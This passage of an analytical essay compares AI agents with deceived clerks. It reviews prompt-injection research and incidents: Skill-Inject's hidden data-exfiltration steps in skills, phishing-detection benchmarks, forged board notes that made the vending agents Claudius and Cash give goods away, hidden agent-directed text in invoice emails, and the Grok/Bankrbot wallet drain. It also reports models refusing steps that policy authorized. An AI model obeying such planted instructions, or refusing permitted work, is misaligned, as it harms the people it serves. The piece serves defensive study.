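Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian use this difficulty to argue that no agent can be both perfectly safe and perfectly useful. In their example, an emailed request for a travel refund states that the department head has approved it. Separating orders from data doesn't help, because the sentence is not an order. The right response depends on whether the department head really approved the refund. An agent that ignores all such statements will also ignore the true ones.

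Their proof compares an honest request with an attack that produces exactly the same evidence, including the results of every check the agent can run. Since the agent has the same information in both cases, it must carry out the request with the same probability, p, in both. It therefore carries out the attack with probability p and blocks the honest request with probability 1 − p, so lowering one probability raises the other by the same amount.

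Suppose the hospital gets 100 notices of new bank details, three of them fraudulent, and they all look alike in every way the agent can examine. If the agent accepts them all, it lets through three frauds. If it rejects them all, it blocks 97 honest suppliers. If it accepts half at random, it lets through 1.5 frauds and blocks 48.5 honest suppliers on average. In the earlier limit on what a check can catch, this is the case where the distance between honest and fraudulent notices is 0.

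Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that the proof doesn't establish that such identical pairs always exist. Whether they do depends on what the agent can verify. If the hospital phones each supplier on a number it already has, most of the 100 notices stop looking alike. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian reply that attackers can invent endless stories while each verification method covers only some of them, and they expect the problem to grow as agents work with less supervision. That is a forecast, so the claim in their paper's title is better supported for agents that can't check what they read than for agents in general.

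Like the earlier limit on checks, the proof applies to clerks as well as agents, so the analogy is strongest here. The proof also limits OpenAI's expectation that a sufficiently intelligent model will resist social engineering better than a person, because intelligence helps an agent tell false requests from honest ones only when the two differ in some way the agent can observe.

### How agents differ from employees

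Thieves can reuse an attack on an agent more easily than one on a clerk. If a thief sends a false email to one clerk at each of 1,000 hospitals, and each clerk independently has a 2% chance of being fooled, about 20 hospitals will pay. If all 1,000 hospitals use the same agent, an email that reliably fools it could fool nearly all of them. The thief may also be able to buy access to the agent and practice on it first. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian found that emails written to fool one company's model usually fooled other companies' models too.

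A clerk who is unsure can ask a colleague. In *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026), the security researchers Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan imagine a drive-through customer who orders a cheeseburger and demands the contents of the cash drawer. A worker in doubt might say "let me ask my boss", but a language model tends to just make the decision. They also argue that people have an interruption reflex, which makes them stop and reconsider when something feels wrong. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that developers generally don't train models to question the authority behind an instruction. These differences are partly design choices, since a developer can make an agent stop and ask. OpenAI's browser agent already asks its user to confirm purchases.

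An agent also has no job to lose. Fear of blame makes some clerks careful, but leads others to obey a supposed chief executive or avoid annoying a customer. According to Schneier on Security, the culture of putting guests first in the hotel fraud punished staff who hesitated. An agent without that fear might resist some kinds of pressure better than a clerk would. Schneier and Raghavan doubt it, because developers train models to please their users, and flattery and false urgency have worked on models.

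Other differences favor the agent. It could read every invoice in a case like Crundwell's, where the auditors said they examined only a sample. It could also compare every bank account in a payment run with the one the hospital used last time. But reading more documents from outside also gives attackers more places to plant text.

Developers can also correct every copy of an agent at once, which no employer can do with its staff. In December 2025, OpenAI retrained its browser agent against newly discovered attacks and gave the new version to all users. The correction covers only attacks similar to those the developer has found, and the copies still share any remaining weakness.

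### Four predictions

If the analogy is sound, it should predict how agents behave in experiments that could also prove it wrong.

If a deceived agent is like a deceived employee, harmful steps that fit the routine should succeed more often than blatant ones. To test this fairly, researchers could ask an agent for the same harmful payment in two ways, once as an ordinary change of bank details and once as an order to ignore the hospital's rules. If both succeed equally often, camouflage makes no difference, and the agent's failure to separate orders from data would better explain why they succeed.

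A check that relies on one sign should stop working once attackers copy that sign. Litvak's email filters stopped working in this way when phishing emails used matching domains. The prediction would be wrong if agents still caught most attacks after attackers copied the sign, for example by using other evidence that was harder to fake.

If deceived AI agents are like deceived employees, they should sometimes accept an official-looking document in place of real authority. Boots (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web*, separates three things an agent must establish about a request: who sent it, whether the evidence supports it, and whether the user has permitted it. A research service may be who it claims to be and still have no right to approve publication. An experimenter could test the prediction by keeping the agent's real permissions the same and adding only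 a document that claims approval. An agent that always consults the permissions should act the same with or without the document. Telling an agent more about where a document came from may not be enough to protect it, and did not help the small model that Boots tested.

A second checker that reads the same record as the first should catch few additional frauds. If two checkers each miss one fraud in ten and their mistakes are unrelated, together they miss only one in 100. If both rely on the same forged letter, they will tend to miss the same frauds, and together they could still miss close to one in ten. An experiment could compare a second checker that sees only the letter with one that also sees the supplier's earlier payments. The analogy predicts that showing the second checker those payments will improve detection more than adding a second checker that sees only the letter.

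## Harmful steps inside instructions written by third parties

In an invoice fraud, the thief feeds a false document into the hospital's own routine, whereas someone who writes a skill for the hospital's agent supplies the routine itself. Suppose a skill for invoices has nine sensible steps and a tenth that copies the supplier list to an outside server after each payment run. The agent relies on the skill to learn how to process an invoice, so the tenth step looks as normal as the others. This makes a harmful step in a skill the closest counterpart to procedural camouflage among attacks on agents.

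Many prompt injection filters look for instructions hidden in data. A skill consists entirely of instructions, so these filters find nothing unusual in it. Designs that fix the agent's plan from trusted sources before it reads outside data have a similar problem, because a skill adds steps to the plan. The hospital has to determine whether it authorized the particular step.

### One backup step under two policies

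Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026) illustrate the problem in *SKILL-INJECT* with a skill for making presentations. They added an instruction to the skill's ordinary design advice, telling the agent to back up every edited file to "our central server". They also wrote two company policies, one that authorizes backups to the central server and calls for one after every change, and one that forbids transfers to unapproved destinations or without proper logging. An agent that makes the backup does its job under the first policy but leaks documents under the second.

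Whether a step is harmful can also depend on what the agent is working with. Schmotz and colleagues point out that sharing a summary with the team is fine for internal documentation but becomes a leak if the summary contains passwords. They draw on contextual integrity, a theory that defines privacy as following a setting's norms about who may share what with whom. Research cited in *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) also found that whether a skill exceeds its authority depends on the task, and that coding agents often get permissions wrong, for instance by omitting necessary ones.

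A user who installs a skill rarely knows all the tasks it will affect. *An Experience Report on Teaching Students to Evaluate AI Agent Skills* (2026) describes installation as a standing authorization for a range of actions. If the hospital installs the invoice skill when its agent handles only glove bills, the copying step may still be there when the agent starts handling payroll.

The format doesn't help users predict this, because it has no binding list of the files and services a skill may use. Li and colleagues contrast skills with ChatGPT plugins, which connected the chatbot to outside services until OpenAI shut them down in April 2024. A plugin could perform only the operations listed in its manifest and went through a review before publication. Without such a list, neither a user nor an auditing tool can tell whether the restrictions on a skill are tight enough.

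*Authoring Agent Skills* (2026) advises users to read a third-party skill in full, including its scripts and links, and to compare each part with the skill's stated purpose. That is reasonable for a short skill, but the presentation skill in Schmotz and colleagues' experiments has 253,002 characters, or roughly 40,000 words. A backup step also fits the purpose of a presentation skill fairly well, so even someone who reads the whole skill might accept it.

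### How Skill-Inject tests agents

Schmotz and colleagues built the Skill-Inject benchmark from 23 skills for work such as document editing, payments and healthcare. They wrote 30 obvious injections, such as deleting all the user's files, which no agent should ever carry out. They also wrote 41 context-dependent injections, like the backup step. Combining these with ordinary user tasks gave 202 pairs, 76 obvious and 126 context-dependent. The success rates below are based on slightly different counts, 82 obvious and 139 context-dependent.

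Each agent worked in an isolated environment containing only the files for its task. A separate language model then used the agent's output and command log to judge whether the agent had finished the user's task and whether it had carried out the injected step.

Schmotz and colleagues ran the context-dependent injections with no policy, with a policy that authorized the step, and with one that forbade it. An ideal agent would always carry out the step when it is authorized and never when it is forbidden. The researchers accept that the right behavior without a policy is unclear, since an agent that refused every unfamiliar step would be of little use.

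| Model | Obvious | Context-dependent, no policy | Step authorized | Step forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | not reported | 64.7% | 68.3% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | 68.3% | 57.6% | 74.8% | 45.3% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 42.7% | 59.7% | 53.2% | 25.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 18.3% | 30.2% | 21.6% | 6.5% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 46.3% | 32.4% | 30.9% | 24.5% |
| Opus 4.5 | 15.9% | 26.6% | 1.4% | 7.2% |
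| Haiku 4.5 | 8.5% | 8.6% | 12.2% | 2.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | not reported | 37.4% | 58.3% | 41.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not reported | 36.7% | 57.6% | 33.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.2% | 67.6% | 85.6% | 56.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 42.7% | 46.0% | 68.3% | 42.4% |

Without a policy, agents carried out between 8.6% and 67.6% of the context-dependent steps, according to the paper's table. The paper's text gives a range of 41% to 79%, which contradicts the table. Haiku 4.5 carried out the smallest share of these steps, but it also finished only 64.8% of its users' tasks, the lowest share of any model in the table, so part of its apparent caution may be a failure to follow the skill at all.

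### Blatant steps did almost as well

Results from three models supported the prediction that harmful steps succeed more often if they fit the routine. GPT-5.2-Codex carried out context-dependent steps 17 percentage points more often than obvious ones, GPT-5.2 12 points more often and Opus 4.5 11 points more often. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini carried out the obvious steps more often, by 14 and 11 points, and the other three models with both scores showed little difference. Many of these gaps could be due to chance, because each model had only 82 tests of one kind and 139 of the other, and several tests reuse the same injection.

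The prediction does not hold on average. In a pooled comparison, Schmotz and colleagues report success rates of 53.8% for context-dependent steps and 53.7% for obvious ones. The eight models with scores for both types average 41.1% and 38.1%, respectively, so the pooled figures probably come from a different set of runs. Both comparisons show little or no difference. The simpler explanation that these agents tended to follow any instruction in a skill fits the results better than camouflage does.

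The test may still underestimate the effect of camouflage, because "obvious" describes the harm and not the wording. One obvious injection locks up the user's documents the way ransomware does, but the researchers presented it as a data security procedure. Another deletes files as part of an integrity check. An agent that considered only the headings of these steps would find them ordinary. The two groups also contain different acts, so the comparison doesn't separate how well a step fits the routine from how much damage it does.

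Moving the harmful code out of the instructions made a clearer difference. When the skill only asked the agent to run an accompanying script that contained the code, success rose to 71.8% for context-dependent steps and 62.8% for obvious ones. Schmotz and colleagues found that in many cases the model ran the script without looking inside it first. Like the manager who approves an invoice without opening it, the agent had access to evidence of the harm but did not use it.

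Schmotz and colleagues also placed each of 36 obvious injections at five different points in a skill, with one run per position. Sonnet 4.5 carried out 66.7% of the injections at least once, and Opus 4.5 carried out 19.4%. They conclude that the position of a step strongly affects its success. But five runs give an attacker five chances even if position makes no difference, and they would have needed five runs at the same position to separate the effect of position from that of repeated attempts. The result still matters for security because an attacker whose skill reaches many users gets many chances.

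### What a written policy changed

On average, the eleven models carried out the context-dependent step 42.5% of the time without a policy, 48.4% when a policy authorized it and 30.3% when a policy forbade it. GPT-5.2's rate had the largest relative drop under the forbidding policy, from 30.2% to 6.5%, and Opus 4.5's fell by nearly as much. Gemini 2.5 Flash carried out the step slightly more often with the forbidding policy than without it.

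The average agent refused 69.7% of the forbidden steps (its detection rate) and 51.6% of the authorized ones (its false alarm rate), a gap of 0.18. An agent that always applied the policy would have a gap of 1. GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini had the widest gap, 0.30, even though it carried out nearly half of the forbidden steps. Opus 4.5 had a negative gap, because it carried out the step 7.2% of the time when it was forbidden and only 1.4% when it was authorized. It was safe because it refused nearly every step, authorized or not, like a clerk who avoids fraud by rejecting every change of bank details.

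In one run, Opus 4.5 finished the user's task but refused the authorized step, describing the policy itself as malicious text made to look authoritative. Schmotz and colleagues suggest that vouching for the step made the model more suspicious. Several other wordings did not reliably solve the problem. An employee usually knows who wrote the staff handbook, but the agent received the policy and the skill as text and could not independently confirm that the company had written either.

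The policies were also poorly written. Both opened with the same statement that some actions described below might seem ambiguous but were necessary, which could easily have weakened a warning that followed it. The rule against "unapproved destinations" did not list the approved ones, so the agent had to guess whether the server in the skill was approved. The companies in the SEC's investigation had a similar weakness in their rules, which required staff to verify a change without explaining how. A clearer policy might have produced a wider gap.

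An attacker can also write the skill's short description, which the agent reads alongside its principal's instructions before it starts work. In a test of three models, adding one sentence to the description raised the attack success rate under the forbidding policy from 26.1% to 43.7%. The same models averaged 46.8% with no policy and an unaltered description, so the added sentence cancelled most of the policy's benefit.

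### Screening skills with a language model

A hospital could have a language model examine each skill before anyone installs it. Schmotz and colleagues tested seven models in this role. Each model read the skill and its scripts and had to answer yes or no to recommending it.

| Screening model | Injected skills rejected | Clean skills rejected | Injected skills rejected although a policy authorized the step |
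|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 95.6% | 2.9% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 92.6% | 4.4% | 95.6% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 89.7% | 8.8% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89.7% | 11.8% | 36.8% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 83.8% | 2.9% | 57.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 82.4% | 2.9% | 36.8% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | 64.7% | 1.5% | 32.4% |

The models were good at telling injected skills from clean ones. Opus 4.5 rejected 95.6% of the injected skills and only 2.9% of the clean ones. This is much better than most agents did while working, perhaps because a screening model has no other task and receives the scripts along with the instructions.

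The models did much worse when company policy authorized the added step. The three strictest rejected nearly all of these authorized skills. Opus 4.5 objected to one because the server was not a recognized backup service and the user had not consented to the transfer. Those objections are sensible for someone who knows nothing about the company. The policy was the model's only evidence that the server belonged to the company.

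A company could avoid some of these false alarms by keeping a list of its own servers and having a program check every destination against it. The language model would then only need to find where a skill sends data out, which it seems to do well. Schmotz and colleagues recommend broader measures. They would give each skill only the permissions it needs and require context-aware authorization for any action with effects outside the agent's environment.

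### What surveys of public collections found

Several groups have scanned public collections of skills to estimate how many are harmful, which experiments with planted steps can't establish. They mostly scanned ClawHub, the marketplace for the personal-assistant agent OpenClaw. The largest of these surveys, *From Instructions to Exploits* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), also reports the counts by the security companies Snyk and Koi Security. Li and colleagues cite an earlier study from January 2026.

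| Survey | Skills examined | Skills with a security weakness | Skills confirmed malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study cited by Li and colleagues | 42,447 | 26.1% | not reported |
| Snyk | 3,984 | 1,467 (37%) | 76 (1.9%) |
| Koi Security | 2,857 | not reported | 341 (12%) |
| Zhao and colleagues | 66,157 | not reported | 627 (0.9%) |

The figures for weaknesses are far higher because they include skills with careless code but no harmful intent behind them. *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (2026) points out that authors publish skills without the automatic checks that mature software collections use to keep out versions with known flaws. Such a weakness may let an attacker in, but it is not procedural camouflage because the skill's author did not put it there on purpose.

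The share of skills that are malicious varies from 0.9% to 12%, partly because a few publishers upload most of the malicious ones. Zhao and colleagues found that two publishers had uploaded 552 of the 627 malicious skills, or 88%. One campaign can therefore raise the share sharply, and one round of removals can lower it. Li and colleagues describe a campaign in February 2026 that compromised at least 1,184 skills in a major marketplace. Zhao and colleagues collected their data in April, when the marketplace may already have deleted many of those skills.

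Zhao and colleagues looked for malicious skills by translating each skill's written instructions into a simple program and linking it to the code in the scripts. This let them trace, for example, a file that the instructions select and a script then sends to a stranger. Each half may look harmless on its own. The tool flagged 2,473 skills, which the researchers ran in isolation and then reviewed by hand. About a quarter were malicious, compared with about 80% of the skills it flagged in a test set where half of all skills were malicious. This share is expected to be lower when malicious skills are rare, as with the fraudulent invoices earlier.

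The screening results from Skill-Inject would have the same problem. Suppose 95 of 10,000 skills are malicious, about the share in ClawHub, and Opus 4.5 screens them at the rates in the table above. It would reject 91 of the malicious skills and about 290 honest ones. A marketplace could have people review the roughly 380 rejections, which is much less work than reviewing all 10,000 skills.

The surveys don't show how often criminals disguise a harmful step as routine work. Zhao and colleagues illustrate their method with a presentation skill that has a mandatory backup step, but that skill comes from a public repository of the research group behind Skill-Inject, so it isn't evidence of a real attack. Hundreds of skills from one publisher suggest mass production more than careful imitation of a particular company's procedures.

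Removing a skill from a marketplace doesn't necessarily protect people who have already installed it, because it stays in effect until they remove it. By July 15, only 23 of the 627 malicious skills were still identifiable in ClawHub's records, 19 labeled malicious and 4 suspicious, but installed copies could still be running. A separate campaign in July 2026 reached more than 1.7 million installations before anyone disrupted it, according to Li and colleagues. It collected passwords and access keys from software developers' computers.

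### Newer models

The models in Skill-Inject are about a year old, and their successors resist planted instructions much better. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports results on 1,810 attacks selected by the security firm Gray Swan. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, 8.5% would mean about 0.6% per attempt. Anthropic's models did better still on Gray Swan's benchmark. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*, the attack success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5.

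Gray Swan's attacks put instructions in untrusted content, where an agent can stay safe by following no instructions. But a skill is useless if the agent ignores its instructions. The improvement may therefore carry over well to obvious injections in skills, such as an instruction to delete every file, and less well to a backup step that the company might have wanted.

OpenAI's tests of office work come closer to that problem. The model works in realistic email, messaging and sales software, with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking files and complicated permissions. The table shows the share of tests with an unwanted outcome. The confirmation policy is a set of written instructions on when the agent must stop and get the user's approval.

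| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data sent where it should not go | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Any unwanted outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |

The policy cut GPT-5.6 Sol's unauthorized transactions by four-fifths, whereas the warnings in Skill-Inject cut the average success rate by less than a third. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but one likely reason for the gap is that OpenAI's policy gives the agent something to do when it is unsure. OpenAI also trains GPT-6 Astra to follow the policy, but the policy did not reduce that model's sending of data, which is the harm in the backup example. The table counts only unwanted outcomes, so an agent that interrupted its user over every harmless step would also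 score well.

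## False documents and false authority put to an AI agent

A thief who can't get a skill installed can still send the agent an email. The email can make the kind of claim Rifkin made to the wire room, about who is asking and who has approved the request, without containing any instructions for software. Researchers and journalists have tried such claims on agents, and criminals have also begun to write messages for agents to read.

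### Eleven models and ten sets of instructions

PhishNChips, Litvak's study of email filters, tested eleven models on 2,000 emails, half of them phishing emails written to deceive people. Each model had to decide by itself whether to follow the link in an email or block it. Litvak ran the test under ten system prompts, which are the standing instructions a developer gives a model, for a total of 220,000 decisions.

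The table shows averages across the models for five of the prompts. The last column is the detection rate minus the false alarm rate.

| What the prompt emphasized | Phishing let through | Honest email blocked | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 7% | 57% | 36 points |
| A balance of security and usefulness | 30% | 30% | 40 points |
| Nothing beyond the task | 43% | 23% | 34 points |
| Helpfulness | 40% | 36% | 25 points |
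| Speed | 55% | 26% | 19 points |

GPT-4o-mini varied most, letting through less than 1% of phishing emails under the security prompt and 97% under the speed prompt. Litvak concludes that it makes little sense to ask which model is safest without asking how its developer configured it. But under the security prompt GPT-4o-mini also blocked about 83% of honest email. Across the table, the share of phishing let through varies by 48 points and the gap by only 21. Much of the difference between prompts was therefore in how suspicious they made the models, not in how well the models told phishing from honest email.

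The speed prompt described an executive assistant whose main concern was to avoid delays. Litvak points out that it was not written as an attack. A hospital could easily give its invoice agent similar instructions.

### When phishing emails copied the favored sign

The models did much better when Litvak told them to compare the sender's domain with the link's. With this instruction, GPT-4o-mini had the 93.7% detection rate and 3.8% false alarm rate mentioned earlier. But 73 of the 1,000 phishing emails used the same domain for the sender and the link, and GPT-4o-mini caught only 30.1% of those, compared with 98.7% of the rest. The averages for all eleven models show the same pattern.

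| Prompt | Detection when domains differed | Detection when domains matched |
|---|---|---|
| Check the domains | 84.6% | 43.1% |
| Check the domains and distrust the content | 92.4% | 46.5% |
| Nothing beyond the task | 54.9% | 81.2% |
| Security | 93.1% | 96.6% |

The instruction to rely on matching domains probably caused the drop. Without special instructions, the models caught more of the 73 emails than of the others, as the third row shows. This is evidence against the explanation that the 73 were harder to recognize because they had businesslike content and no urgent language. Litvak also examined 281 longer replies in which models explained why they had let a matching email through. Of these, 98% cited the match, and about a tenth mentioned something suspicious but dismissed it because the domains agreed.

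This mostly confirms the second prediction, that a check relying on one sign stops working once attackers copy that sign. Under the plain instruction to check domains, seven of the eleven models caught fewer than half of the matching emails. The other four still caught most of them, and Qwen 3 caught 94.5%. Qwen 3's rate was high partly because it blocked a lot of email in general, including 43.3% of honest email. But it blocked matching emails about 51 points more often than honest ones, roughly twice GPT-4o-mini's gap, so it must have used other evidence as well.

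Litvak then gave the models permission to block a matching email if something else looked wrong. GPT-4o-mini's detection of matching emails rose to 76.7%, with 8.2% false alarms. Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught 98.6% but blocked 51.9% of legitimate email.

Litvak also reran ten matching emails that three models had let through under this prompt. Each model let through at least seven, as expected for emails chosen because they had worked before. In their replies, the models described attacker-registered domains as established businesses. An email doesn't include its domain's registration date, so better instructions can't supply it. Litvak recommends tools that look it up.

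The low false alarm rates depend on Litvak's synthetic email. The honest messages contained no urgent language or requests to verify anything, although real suppliers send both, and nearly all had matching domains. Litvak also tested 100 honest emails that linked to another domain, as invitations to video meetings often do. GPT-4o-mini blocked 72% of them and Grok 4.1 blocked 89%. An office that shares documents through outside services would see far more than 3.8% false alarms. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and Litvak left out slower, more expensive models that reason at length.

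*AgentPhishing* (2026) tested a newer model, Qwen3.7-Plus, against an attacker that kept revising its emails. The model's detection rate fell from 91.7% to zero, and its compliance rate rose from 8.3% to 83.3%. These percentages are all multiples of one-twelfth, so the test may have used as few as twelve emails. The revised attack was much weaker against other models, with an average score of 0.295 compared with 0.950 against Qwen3.7-Plus. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian found that emails written to fool one company's model usually fooled others, so this result is somewhat reassuring.

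Checking more than one sign of authenticity helps only if the attacker can't fake them all. In *ClawSafety* (2026), an agent rejected a forged change to wire details that conflicted with its records, but accepted one when the attacker had also planted records that matched it.

### The Wall Street Journal's vending machine

In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal let an AI agent run a vending machine in its newsroom, as Joanna Stern describes in the newspaper's *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025). Anthropic and the startup Andon Labs set up the agent, which they called Claudius. It started with $1,000, chose the stock, set the prices and bargained with customers over the workplace chat. Stern had to approve every purchase the first version made, but the second version could place orders of up to $80 without her approval.

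The AI agent Claudius at first refused to order a PlayStation 5 under any conditions. Then nearly 70 journalists joined the chat. One of them, Katherine Long, exchanged more than 140 messages with Claudius before it agreed to give everything away for two hours. Her colleague Rob Barry invented a company policy on disclosing someone's identity in the chat, told Claudius it was violating that policy, and demanded that it stop charging. Claudius cut every price to zero. It also ordered the PlayStation, a live fish and some wine around the same time, and the business ended up more than $1,000 in the red.

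Anthropic's second version used a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and added a second agent, "Seymour Cash", as Claudius's chief executive. For a while the pair turned down price cuts and special requests. Long then produced a document stating that the business was a public-benefit corporation whose mission included fun for the newspaper's employees. She also forged notes of a meeting at which the board had supposedly suspended Cash's authority to approve decisions and stopped all for-profit sales.

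Claudius told Cash that the notes appeared to be fabricated and looked like attempted fraud. Cash replied that Claudius should not follow any orders based on them unless one of four named people confirmed the meeting. After the two agents discussed it further, Cash accepted the board's decision, and everything was free again. Stern's article mentions no confirmation from any of the four.

Camouflage explains this poorly, because both agents had recognized the forgery. The case is more like those in the SEC's investigation where staff obeyed crude emails from supposed executives despite obvious warning signs. Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that the model lost track of its goals because so many messages had built up. Anthropic also said that this model had fewer safeguards than the ones it offers to the public.

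Cash's proposed check was weak in any case, because any of the four people could have confirmed the meeting as a joke. They were journalists in the same chat, apparently the ones the forged notes named as board members, and one of them seems to have been Barry. Nobody at the newspaper had the authority to suspend Cash, and a message to Anthropic or Andon Labs would have settled the matter.

The $80 limit didn't help either, because it applied to orders, and Claudius lost the stock by changing prices. A limit on refunds, such as the one OpenAI recommends for customer service, would have the same weakness if the agent could also give discounts. Human approval didn't stop the PlayStation order under the first version, but Stern was writing an article about the experiment and had little reason to prevent it.

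The third prediction was that agents would sometimes accept an official-looking document in place of real authority. Claudius and Cash did, but the newsroom had no comparison group. Long had already got free goods from the first version without any document, so her persistence may have mattered more than the forged notes. Boots cites research in which appeals to authority made language models more willing to comply with objectionable requests. This suggests that claims of authority have some effect of their own.

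Other agents have resisted such claims. In one test in *Agents of Chaos* (2026), two agents received a manipulative email and both refused at once. One listed the email's urgency and appeal to authority as typical of social engineering. But neither seriously considered that the email might be genuine, and they could check identities only through platforms that an attacker might have taken over. They might have refused a request in a real emergency just as confidently.

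### Why procedures helped in Anthropic's own shop

Anthropic had been running Claudius in its own offices before the newspaper's trial, and employees there also tried to trick it. The first phase lost money, but weeks with a loss became rare in the second, according to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025). The report lists forcing Claudius to follow procedures among the most effective changes, a lesson Anthropic summed up as "bureaucracy matters". When a customer asked for a new product, Claudius now had to research the price and delivery time before making an offer. Its prices and promised waits increased, but both became more realistic.

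Besides adding the procedures, Anthropic switched to newer models and made Claudius's inventory system show what each item had cost. Anthropic's employees also gradually tired of asking for discounts. Anthropic judged that the supervising agent was little help and may have made things worse. Because Anthropic did not test the changes separately, its view of the procedures is an informed opinion.

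It is a plausible one, though, because the research step gave Claudius facts its customers did not control. An employee could insist that a tungsten cube was worth $10, but couldn't change the price on a wholesaler's website. The forged board notes also described a procedure, with a meeting, a vote and a suspension, but every claim in them came from Long. A procedure protects an agent if some step requires evidence from a source other than the person making the request, because anyone who knows the steps can supply their own document or statement.

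An agent that gives weight to rules may also give weight to invented ones. At Anthropic, an engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Claudius and Cash were ready to agree until another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Cash cancelled the deal. Unlike Barry's rule, this one was real, but in both cases the agent's evidence was a message from someone in the chat. Claudius could have looked up the law on the web, but a newspaper's internal policy might not appear anywhere an agent can search.

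Claudius also wrongly recognized an employee as chief executive of Anthropic's shop. When employees voted on a name for the new supervising agent, one of them said that their whole part of the organization had voted for "Big Dawg". Claudius accepted this one voter's report of the count without evidence. The employee then proposed changing the name to "Big Mihir", after the colleague who had suggested it. Claudius seems to have confused naming the chief executive with choosing one, and it announced that Mihir had won the job. Anthropic's staff had to step in and restore Cash, the supervising agent.

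### The email that claimed full authorization

The attack email that OpenAI published imitated office work more carefully than anything in the vending machine trials. Its harmful step was to send an employee's name and address to an outside website, which the email presented as a compliance system. The surrounding tasks included finishing job descriptions and checking a budget with the finance department. The stranger who wanted the data also made the claim of "full authorization."

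The email succeeded half the time in tests where the user had asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails and check every source that might have information about their process for new employees. That request probably helped the attacker a good deal, because looking up an employee's details seemed to be part of the task. OpenAI reports no victims, and it does not give the number of tests or the success rate for other requests, so the 50% figure applies only to one combination of email and task that favored the attacker.

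OpenAI says that most attacks it knows of against ChatGPT try to extract private information from a conversation, and that most fail because the model refuses. To catch the rest, it has added a check on outgoing data. If ChatGPT is about to send a third party something it learned in the conversation, the software either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation or blocks the transfer. This check can work even if ChatGPT doesn't recognize an email as false. It wouldn't stop a payment to the wrong supplier account, because paying a supplier requires sending the supplier's details to the bank.

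### An invoice campaign written for people and agents

Criminals first used prompt injections in email mostly to make AI security tools classify harmful emails as safe. In *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection*, Scholten and Filar (2026) reported in June that almost all the injections their company had been seeing had this purpose. The company, Sublime Security, sells email protection. In October it found an invoice fraud designed to give work to the recipient's own agent.

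*Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes an email campaign that Sublime observed on October 22. The emails went mainly to financial controllers, the managers in charge of a company's accounts. They appeared to come from the company's chief executive or a co-founder and included a fake invoice for about $88,000 in the name of a real cybersecurity firm. The thieves invented an earlier conversation to make the bill look expected and offered a 10% discount that was about to expire. They also used text hidden from human readers to ask any AI agent to forward the message and its invoice to what looked like the company's accounts payable address.

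Forwarding a bill to accounts payable is routine office work, and the agent would not have to pay anybody or reveal a secret. If it obeyed, a clerk would receive the invoice from the controller's mailbox instead of a stranger's, and might reasonably assume that the controller had looked at it. Staff at companies in the SEC's investigation may have made the same assumption when a colleague passed them a supplier's new bank details.

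There is no evidence that an agent obeyed, and Trent reports no forwarded invoice or payment. When Sublime Security tried the email on several models, some never mentioned the hidden text, some repeated it in a summary, and some recognized the attack and advised reporting it. The company's *Shut down prompt injection attacks targeting AI email agents and tools* describes such attacks as fairly new and still changing quickly. Sublime has a commercial interest in these attacks being taken seriously, which makes the absence of a victim in its findings more significant.

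The campaign doesn't show that the thieves expected much from agents either. Its visible part was already an established fraud on people. Smalley (2026) reported in *Microsoft sees some new wrinkles in invoice-scam emails* that in early August Microsoft found more than a million emails with a similar fake conversation between an executive and a supplier, asking for nearly $50,000. Adding a sentence for agents takes almost no effort, so it could be worth doing even if it rarely works. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* that the security company Barracuda had also found phishing emails aimed at both people and AI assistants.

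### One confirmed loss

Criminals have also tried to get payments directly from agents. Mascellino's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to make visiting agents pay in cryptocurrency. Successful attacks seem to be rare. In May 2026, the security company Darktrace counted only a handful of confirmed victims of prompt injection (*How email delivered prompt injection attacks can target enterprise AI*, 2026). The true number is probably higher, because victims may not notice an attack or may keep quiet about it.

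The clearest financial loss occurred on May 4, 2026, according to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI. An attacker deceived two AI systems, xAI's chatbot Grok and a cryptocurrency agent called Bankrbot, with a message on the social network X. The OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) reports that the systems transferred 3 billion tokens worth $150,000 to $200,000.

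Bankrbot's operator, Bankr, automatically creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, and whoever controls the account controls the wallet. CryptoSlate's *Grok's crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* explains that the attacker therefore never needed the wallet's private key, the secret number that normally authorizes a transfer. Grok replies to strangers in public, so Bankr had in effect let Grok's replies spend money. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* reports that, according to Bankr's founder, nobody at xAI administered the wallet and about 80% of the money had come back. If the estimated loss of $150,000 is right, about $30,000 was still missing.

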